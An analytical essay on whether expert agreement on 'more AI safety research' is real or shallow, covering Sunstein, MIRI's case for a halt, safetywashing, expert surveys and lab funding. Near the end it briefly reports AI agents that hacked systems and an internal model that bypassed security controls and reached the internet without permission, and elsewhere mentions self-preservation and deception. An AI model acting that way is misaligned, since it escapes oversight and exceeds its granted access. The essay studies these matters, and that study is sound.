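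An agreement that requires little sacrifice may still be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on a course of action but differ on the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people in legal disputes try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that a factory must pay for polluting a river, although one cares about economic efficiency and the other about the rights of the people downstream. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect.

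His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea from law to democratic discussion. They open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observes that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree about secondary ends.

More safety research looks like a secondary end of this kind, since people who want to win the AI race and people who want to stop it can both support it. But the comparison with law is imperfect. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) separates agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. "More safety research" is closer to "freedom of speech", a phrase that people can accept before they have worked out what it requires. Sunstein thinks such phrases are crucial to making constitutions. But countries with constitutions usually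 also have courts that decide what the phrases mean in a given case, and AI researchers have no such body.

I think a more serious difference is that the judges disagree only about reasons, while AI researchers also disagree about what to do. They agree on doing more safety research but not on whether to slow down. Leaving their reasons aside would not help them decide whether a company should train its next model this year.

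Sociologists have a related idea, the boundary object, which several groups can share because each interprets it in its own way. Star and Griesemer developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) from the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. The museum depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers. *Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the concept, notes that they all had different concerns. A dead animal could be scientific evidence to the director and a source of income to a trapper, and the museum could add it to the collection without the two agreeing on why it mattered.

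Safety research can work as a boundary object in this way. Grace and colleagues found that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Both worries are reasons to want safety research, though perhaps not the same research. In 2010 Star pointed out that many scholars had adopted the flexible meaning of boundary objects but neglected the rest of the idea, including the working arrangements around them. Researchers who tick "more" in a survey share a phrase, but they don't gain working arrangements like those around the specimens that the museum's contributors handled.

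In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that people in AI policy should deliberately seek incompletely theorized agreements. They address the divide between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the dangers of much more advanced systems. They recommend setting such a disagreement aside when nobody is likely to resolve it soon and a practical problem is urgent. They fear that otherwise policymakers will see the field as a collection of interest groups, and the chance to influence policy may pass.

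Their examples come from other technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 turned into a caricature of the whole field, and a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly was lost. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

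For AI, Stix and Maas suggest agreements on publishing research that others could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation and on protecting citizens from manipulation. Both camps can support the same rule on disinformation, even if one wants to protect the next election and the other wants a society that can still reason together when far more powerful AI arrives.

The agreement has to be specific, though. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that specifies safety tests with a statement that developers should ensure "responsible AI development". They call a vague agreement a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return. "More safety research" is somewhere in between, because it identifies an activity that someone can fund, but not how much of it or which projects.

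### Whether a shallow agreement is worth having

Defenders of shallow agreement can reply that institutions often start from such agreements. Money for safety research pays for staff, the staff develop tests, and people from opposing camps get used to working together. Stix and Maas credit incompletely theorized agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. An institute with a vague mandate could also produce the evidence needed later to decide about pace, and rejecting the institute because its founders wanted it for different reasons would be foolish.

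The counter-reply is that such an agreement lasts only while there is enough money and computing power for everyone. A company with a growing budget can hire safety researchers without taking anything from its other teams, but when computing power is short, every safety experiment takes the place of some capabilities work.

An agreement to support safety research also may not settle what to do when time is short. Suppose a safety team finds a serious flaw a week before its company plans to release a new model. One manager wants to wait until engineers have fixed it. Another wants to go ahead with extra monitoring because a rival is about to release a similar model. Both supported the safety team, but they never agreed on what to do with its findings. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, because people who have skipped the underlying disagreement may not know where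 their agreement will break down.

The counter-reply does not fully defeat the reply, since the second company to face such a flaw would still be better off with a safety team than without one. But it does show that a shallow agreement helps much more with starting safety work than with deciding what happens when that work conflicts with someone's other goals.

One could test how much supporters of safety research agree by asking them to divide a fixed budget among named projects. Similar choices would suggest that they agree on more than the phrase "safety research". If half of them spent everything on reducing bias and the other half on controlling superintelligence, they would agree on very little.

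A version of the education experiment could test what researchers would give up for more safety research. The survey would randomly assign each researcher a safety question that mentions either no trade-off, a cut to capabilities research, a cut to their own field, or a six-month delay to new models. If mentioning a trade-off lowered support from 70% to 60%, that would suggest the agreement is fairly deep, while a fall to 25% would suggest that many researchers support safety research only when they have to give up little for it.

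Stability under pressure is harder to measure in a survey, because people are bad at predicting what they will do when a rival pulls ahead or the money runs out. Better evidence comes from what companies and governments do at such moments, especially whether they still give safety research the staff and computing power they promised. Supporters could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, they might agree exactly on which projects they want but refuse to fund them.

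## The view that asking for research puts off the decision on pace

A call for more safety research can do harm if people treat it as an answer to how fast AI should advance. Companies keep building more capable systems while governments wait for findings, and AI advances at a speed nobody chose. This could happen even if everyone who supports the research is sincere.

### The argument in four premises

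1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may arrive before researchers know how to make them safe.
2. A call for more research commits nobody to wait for the results.
3. The call makes developers who carry on look responsible.
4. Without the call, more people would press for a decision to slow down.

If all four are true, calling for research makes it more likely that companies will build dangerous systems before anyone can control them.

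The claim about commitment is true of the survey, since researchers who ticked "more" did not say what companies should do if the research is late. By contrast, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that would make development depend on research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the statement as calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

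It is harder to show that calling for more research makes developers look responsible. Tobacco firms paid for research partly to delay regulation, but this does not prove that AI companies are doing the same.

The fourth premise is the weakest. At least half of the surveyed researchers who want more safety research do not want AI progress to slow down, so calling for research cannot be distracting them from a slowdown they would otherwise demand. It could still distract the third of researchers who do prefer slower progress, or politicians who hear that the experts agree on research and assume that research is enough. There is some evidence that people who worry about AI have been reluctant to consider slowing it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, complains that the AI safety community thought seriously about related ideas,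 such as advancing protective technologies first, but hardly considered working to slow AI down now.

### Advocates of a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, once put its hopes in safety research. It told its donors that it worked mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and then turned to warning the public (MIRI, 2025). Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

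MIRI's *The Problem* explains the reasoning in more detail. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until a modern AI system performs well, instead of engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody knows how to identify a goal in those numbers or put one there. Training rewards only behaviour that developers can observe, so the system could still have the hidden failures that Kokotajlo worries about.

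Engineers in other fields could learn from their accidents. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the book's website, points out that early submarines often flooded or exploded. Designers improved them partly by studying the wrecks. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with superintelligence, the first serious failure could leave nobody to study it.

MIRI also expects even a well-funded crash programme to fail, because the people in charge could not tell sound proposals from unsound ones and every researcher would have reasons to oversell their own. It describes the industry's existing work on aligning superintelligence as minimal and says it often seems to be "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". Aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, and MIRI thinks the world is very unlikely to have that long unless governments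 halt development.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, tracks AI chips and prohibits some research on AI algorithms. The restrictions might last decades. One condition for lifting them could be that alignment researchers had a record of solving such problems over several years.

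Many people who share MIRI's worry think MIRI is too confident. In the discussion under MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. The commenter also noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made it unnecessary, so a field can look stuck shortly before it advances. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that anyone could be so certain this far ahead, but put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50% and thought this more than enough to justify a pause.

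Dai's position shows that the case for a halt does not require MIRI's pessimism. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough. The case against *calling for research* does require something close to that pessimism, as some invented figures show. MIRI's research leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. Suppose it is 90% if the race continues and 10% if governments agree on a halt, and that the chance of a halt is 20%. The overall risk is then

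0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%

If more research lowers the risk from the race to 89% and does nothing else, the gain disappears if talk of research also cuts the chance of a halt from 20% to just under 19%. In the earlier example, where research removed a tenth of a much smaller risk, the effect on pace would have to be far larger to cancel the gain. People who think alignment research can achieve a fair amount therefore have much less reason to worry that it distracts from a halt.

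### Critics of the companies

Other critics suspect that the companies talk about safety, and about slowing down, because it is good for business. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours.

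Andrew Cullen asked in The Conversation, a site where academics comment on the news, whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". EconoTimes republished the article as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Cullen accepts that recent incidents have shown real dangers, but lists several ways in which a slowdown could benefit the companies:

- It could put off strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.
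- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller rivals, especially Chinese ones, from catching up.
- The companies could concentrate on earning back the enormous sums they have spent.
- If models stopped improving for technical reasons, a pause would be a convenient explanation.

The last suggestion looks weaker now, because models kept improving quickly that autumn. The suggestion about legislation is closest to the postponement argument, since a voluntary slowdown that prevents a binding law leaves the companies in control of the pace. But none of this shows that the slowdown is a bad idea, because a rule can protect Anthropic's profits and also make a catastrophe less likely.

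Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) goes further and accuses the executives of an "ulterior motive", to keep control of the market. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in opposing export limits, but readers can easily check its main observation, that the executives' companies were still buying computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. After more than a thousand AI insiders asked Washington for ways to slow AI down, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same complaint, writing "They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

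Some scholars think the larger problem is that this talk leaves out the harm companies are already doing. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause. They argued that it directed attention to imaginary future machines and away from present harm, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data. If they are right, a large programme of research on superintelligence would do the same.

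The evidence that worry about existential risk crowds out worry about present harms is weak, at least among the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how funders divide their money or how legislators divide their time, where crowding out is more plausible because money and time are limited.

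MIRI and these critics would disagree about almost any law on AI. MIRI thinks the companies understate the danger, while Gebru and colleagues think talk of superintelligence exaggerates what the technology can do. Yet both believe that companies can use concern about safety to avoid outside control. That could be true whichever of them is right about the danger.

### Safetywashing as an accusation

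People who make this complaint often call the practice "safetywashing", after "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Some people working on AI ethics were apparently using the word by 2018, and it later spread among alignment researchers. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists typical tactics, such as passing off other desirable qualities as safety or promoting only the approach to safety that suits the company.

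A reader commenting on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. A factory's carbon emissions can be measured, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a company is approaching AI safety correctly. The reader added that making a model less biased may well be relevant to safety, though Vaintrob had treated it as a different goal.

Still, the accusation can be tested against a particular project, because it is about whether a company describes the work misleadingly. Research that fails is not safetywashing if the company was honest about its chances. Suppose a company announces a safety project that makes its chatbot follow instructions more reliably. The company would probably have done this for its customers anyway, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof. There would be strong support for the accusation if the company told legislators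 that the project would keep superintelligence under control while its researchers said otherwise. There would also be some support if the company's evidence of progress was a score that rises whenever models become more capable, as scores on some safety benchmarks do.

Perhaps the most useful test is whether a bad result could change the company's plans. One did in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on models after finding that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

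### Replies from supporters of research

Supporters of research can cite the same episode to argue more broadly that **research produces the evidence that could justify slowing down**. This argument works well for dangers that testers can measure, such as skill at hacking, but less well for a system that conceals its aims. Even when the evidence is clear, people still have to decide whether to slow down. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The month before, OpenAI had stopped because of an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hacking of Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training.

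Some opponents of a pause also have reasons that safety research cannot address. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A worrying test result from an American company would not overcome this objection unless China also found it convincing. The reply to the charge of delay would be much stronger if companies and governments said in advance which findings would make them stop.

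**A halt needs verification methods that are not ready yet.** Bessent's objection is partly about trust, and research could help with that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that most proposed methods for checking whether countries keep such an agreement are immature and need substantial time for testing. Few people have been working on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising line of work, hardware that can enforce rules about its own use, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected after that.

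This is a good reason to pay for verification research, but not to put off every decision until it is finished. Scher and colleagues think inspectors with physical access to data centres could start verifying with existing technology, and they warn that delay makes verification harder. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Their treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, an equally strict limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

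A single company does not need a treaty to stop either. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to Scott Alexander, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company halt its capabilities research on its own terms and move staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if its rivals did not pause too. Such a pause might be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

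**Pausing before researchers know what to fix wastes the time gained.** During a delay, people will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, when researchers would have the system available to study. But he counts only the interests of people alive now, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a longer wait.

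The reply is strongest against a short pause with no plan for using it. It is weaker against a halt that stops only capabilities research, because alignment researchers could keep working, and governments could use the time to prepare for mass unemployment or dangerous concentrations of power. Scher and colleagues would also let researchers study existing models. However, MIRI argues that many alignment problems do not appear in weaker systems, so decades of experiments on those models might miss the problems that matter most. Researchers would then need a theory good enough to predict how stronger systems behave. Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough, and would rather find ways to make people more intelligent first. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that no monitoring regime can last forever, so the halt could not be counted on to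 last until either effort succeeded.

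## Whether experts mean the same work by safety research

Two researchers who want more safety research may want different projects. One might want better ways to detect fake videos, and the other might want proof that a superintelligent system would obey its operators. A funder could spend more on safety research and still not support the work that one of them wants.

Several groups of experts have answered more specific questions. They were different people answering in different years, so their answers may differ partly because of who took part.

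### The alignment problem

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked about alignment, after showing respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People can't easily write down everything they value, so the objective they give an AI system may leave something out. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, Russell argues, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a system that controls the speed of a company's delivery vans, and is told only to minimize delivery times, has no reason to keep that speed safe for pedestrians. Russell adds that a capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

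Respondents then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem (1,322 answers). They also said how valuable it was to work on the problem today (1,321) and how hard the problem was (1,274), both compared with other problems in AI.

| Importance | Value of working on it today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 5% | Much less valuable: 8% | Much easier: 3% |
| Not an important problem: 9% | Less valuable: 22% | Easier: 10% |
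| Moderately important: 32% | As valuable: 39% | As hard: 30% |
| Very important: 41% | More valuable: 22% | Harder: 36% |
| Among the most important: 13% | Much more valuable: 9% | Much harder: 21% |

Only 14% of respondents dismissed the alignment problem, but when asked to compare alignment with other work, 31% called it more valuable and 30% called it less valuable.

The answers on difficulty may explain some of this. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it "crazy" not to put alignment among the field's most important problems. The discussion there includes the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that a problem is important because there is "a reasonable attack" on it, not because of its consequences. A researcher who thought alignment vital but saw no promising way to work on it in 2023 could sensibly have answered "very important"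 and "less valuable". AI Impacts does not report how many people gave both answers.

The middle answer on value is also ambiguous. Suppose AI has twenty equally valuable problems and alignment gets 2% of researchers' time. Someone comparing whole problems would call alignment "as valuable" as the others and might want its share to rise to 5%, while someone considering what one more researcher could achieve might choose the same answer to mean that the current balance is right. About 70% of respondents favoured more work on alignment if everyone in the middle reasoned the first way, but only 31% did if they all reasoned the second way.

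The answers to the alignment question do not contradict the result on safety research, but they show that many supporters of safety research may not want alignment, its best-known branch, to grow at the expense of other AI research.

### What researchers worry about most

Researchers might agree more about which dangers matter than about how to study them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that let researchers answer in their own words. In June and July 2024, a University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The team offered no payment and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The response rate was 7.6%, about half what AI Impacts achieved. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations.

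One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 written answers. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and assigned up to three to each answer.

| Most common worries | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
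| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |

Existential risk came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this as a correction to the field of AI safety, which they think focuses too much on long-term, speculative dangers.

The 3% figure for existential risk depends a good deal on how the team drew its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. For example, it filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, not existential risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) By contrast, the AI Impacts questions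 on extinction explicitly included "severe disempowerment". Adding these four categories to existential risk gives at most 12%, which is still a minority but much more than 3%. The true total is probably lower because some answers fall into more than one category.

Even the narrow category was not unusually small, since the average category in the full list had a share of 2.7%. The shares add up to about 137% because some answers fell into several categories.

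**Researchers may take the risk of catastrophe seriously without naming it as their top worry.** The question allowed only one answer, so a researcher could name misinformation, which is already happening, and also think that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many do seem to give it odds like that. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of their respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. They surveyed different people eight months earlier, but opinion would have had to change enormously for 97% of researchers to be dismissing the risk by the summer of 2024.

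Someone who named malicious use may also have had a catastrophe in mind, since the London team's category would cover engineered viruses as well as ordinary crime. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents thought the risk of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues distrust figures like Grace's. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ. They also object that a group focused on existential risk ran the survey. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that "various misunderstandings" have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

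The criticism of the probabilities has some merit. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it gave the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers may answer more consistently because they are used to numbers, but their 5% or 10% is still not a measurement.

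However, O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they write that the AI Impacts survey doesn't allow for other ways of looking at risk. In it, 1,345 people rated eleven scenarios separately, most of them unrelated to extinction, and each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents. The criticism also doesn't apply to the finding that 70% want more safety research, because that question didn't involve estimating probabilities.

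The London survey is good evidence that AI researchers who support safety research don't all share one fear. It is weaker evidence about which research they want, because someone who worries most about jobs may think that economists should study that problem and that AI researchers should work on making models reliable.

### How specialists rate 105 research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate technical research on AI "reliability and security", which they divided into 105 areas. The team, led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers it used as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Each participant chose the fields they knew and could skip any area within them. They made 546 assessments, about five per area.

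Specialists rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team then multiplied the two averages:

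promise = importance × tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Both ratings must be high for an area to score well, since a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability gives only 10.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
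| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| *Lowest five:* | | | |
| Applying control theory to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |
| Stopping people from copying a model by querying it | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| Double descent (how errors change as models grow) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
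| Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The specialists preferred practical work on detecting danger to theory about why AI systems learn as they do. This general preference is more reliable than the exact ranking of research areas. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its score would have fallen to about 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth.

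O'Brien and colleagues also left out of the ranking 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The survey therefore can't show whether specialists would rank research on bias above or below research on biological weapons, though both count as safety research under the AI Impacts definition. The threshold for severe harm might have lowered the rank of bias research anyway, since discrimination rarely causes a hundred identifiable deaths.

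The choice of research projects also depends on the budget. Specialists gave access control, which includes limiting who can reach a model's internal parameters, an average of 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They gave securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues think such work needs larger programmes over more years. A government with a billion dollars and a charity with ten million could therefore accept the same ratings but choose different projects.

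**How far the raters differed.** O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If people picked their answers from 1 to 5 at random, the variance would be about 2. For work on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in a model, which 16 people rated, it was 0.29, so nearly everyone gave similar answers. The five areas with the most agreement were mostly about testing or monitoring, and all of them were among the 15 most promising. (High ratings leave less room to differ, which exaggerates the contrast a little.)

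Specialists disagreed most about building AI systems whose design lets someone verify that they are safe. Twelve people rated this area, and their ratings had a variance of 2.80, higher than expected from random answers. Some evidently thought the work was essential and practical, while others thought it was neither.

How much experts agree on interpretability research depends on how specifically it is described. The White House wants more of it, and it is the first example of safety research in the AI Impacts definition. Specialists largely agreed that checking whether interpretability methods work, and applying them, was promising (variance 0.44), but they disagreed sharply about tracing the features and circuits inside a model that produce its behaviour (variance 2.56). Only seven or eight people rated each area, so the numbers are rough, but "more interpretability research" could mean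 money for work that some specialists consider a poor use of it.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists safety research that its contributors broadly agree on. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss a draft. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, along with someone from MIRI, which wants governments to halt the work those companies do. They took part as individuals and did not necessarily endorse every sentence.

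The document divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** is about finding out how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model helps people plan biological attacks.
- **Development** covers deciding how a system should behave, building it to behave that way, and verifying the result.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong. In 2025 this also included preparing society for failures and misuse.

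The boundaries between the categories are loose. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "non-equivalent definitions" of key terms, and do not claim that their own are better. "Alignment" is one such term. A common definition covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists know so little about what goals today's systems have, if any, that most research deals only with behaviour. Russell's argument, which the AI Impacts respondents read, is about goals, so a researcher could think it misguided and still do alignment research.

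Contributors did not have to agree about the size of the danger either. The document quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that some experts consider losing control of AI in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Song and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason for more research on the risk. Here the argument from robustness seems to work as its defenders hope, since people with very different beliefs support the same research.

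The 2025 document has "priorities" in its title but does not rank the work it lists. It lists building systems with guaranteed safety alongside monitoring, although O'Brien's specialists agreed about the value of monitoring and disagreed about verifiable design. It also leaves out policy research, which the AI Impacts definition includes as an example.

The 2026 edition goes somewhat further. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made societal resilience a fourth area after a year of growing misuse, which brings the document closer to what Kapoor and colleagues want. They also single out work that recent events have made critical:

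- preventing misuse and preparing for it;
- making open-weight models safer, meaning models that anyone can download and alter;
- testing and controlling systems that can recognize a test or resist oversight.

But they do not say which of these should come first, and they add separate lists of priorities for seven policy areas, from hacking to mental health. This is of limited help to a funder who can afford only a few projects. The conclusion reports a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to prioritize the research.

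Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research directions and sharing many of the findings benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". The list was easier to agree on than a ranking would have been, because it lets each contributor keep their own subject without implying that some contributors' work matters less. This fits the view that the agreement is an easy compromise, though people can also leave a list unranked because they don't know the right order.

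For some harms, getting companies to act may matter more than further research. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children comparatively mature, and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. In this area, a binding rule for companies would do more than extra research funding.

### How much agreement remains

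Experts agree most on the general need for more safety research, which 70% of AI researchers supported in 2023. They also seem to agree on a broad list of useful work, since people from rival companies and countries helped write one at a conference. But those experts were invited, so they probably agreed more than a random sample would. Experts agree less consistently on which work to prioritize. Researchers split evenly on whether alignment is more or less valuable than other problems in AI, and their greatest worries are spread across dozens of subjects.

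Some agreement remains even on individual research areas. The specialists who rated these areas mostly agreed on testing for dangerous abilities and on monitoring AI agents, and the Singapore documents recommend both. A government could fund that work now and expect few objections from experts, whatever they think about the pace of AI progress.

Experts agree less about how to make a system safe after a test has shown it is dangerous. This matters for plans to slow down, because under several of them development would resume when researchers can show that the next system is safe. The limited evidence available suggests that specialists disagree most about how to build a system whose safety can be shown.

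## Whether supporters give anything up for safety research

Companies and governments decide how much safety research gets done, and they supply the money, staff, computing power and time for it. Most of the researchers who want more of it don't make those decisions, so what companies and governments give up is only indirect evidence of the researchers' sincerity. But it does show how far the agreement holds when acting on it means giving something up.

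### Money and staff

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical work and 500 on other work, such as policy. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, a method that can easily miss academics who do similar work outside a safety group. Even so, 600 is small compared with the number of people who published at six leading venues in a single year, which AI Impacts found was roughly 21,800.

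Public funding is also modest. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and pays for outside research, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a similar institute, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American one. These sums pay for testing and administration as well as research.

By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centres and the chips inside them. That is over 3,000 times the British institute's budget. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the data centres also serve ordinary customers and the British figure excludes what the companies spend on their own safety teams. But it suggests that these companies could afford much more safety research, since 1% of their capital spending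 would pay for about 35 such institutes.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because the fifth was based on the computing power it had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

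Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

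This supports the view that the agreement is a compromise in which supporters give up little. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it, but the company put products first when safety research needed the same chips.

### What Anthropic gave up in November 2026

More recent measures have delayed companies' work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

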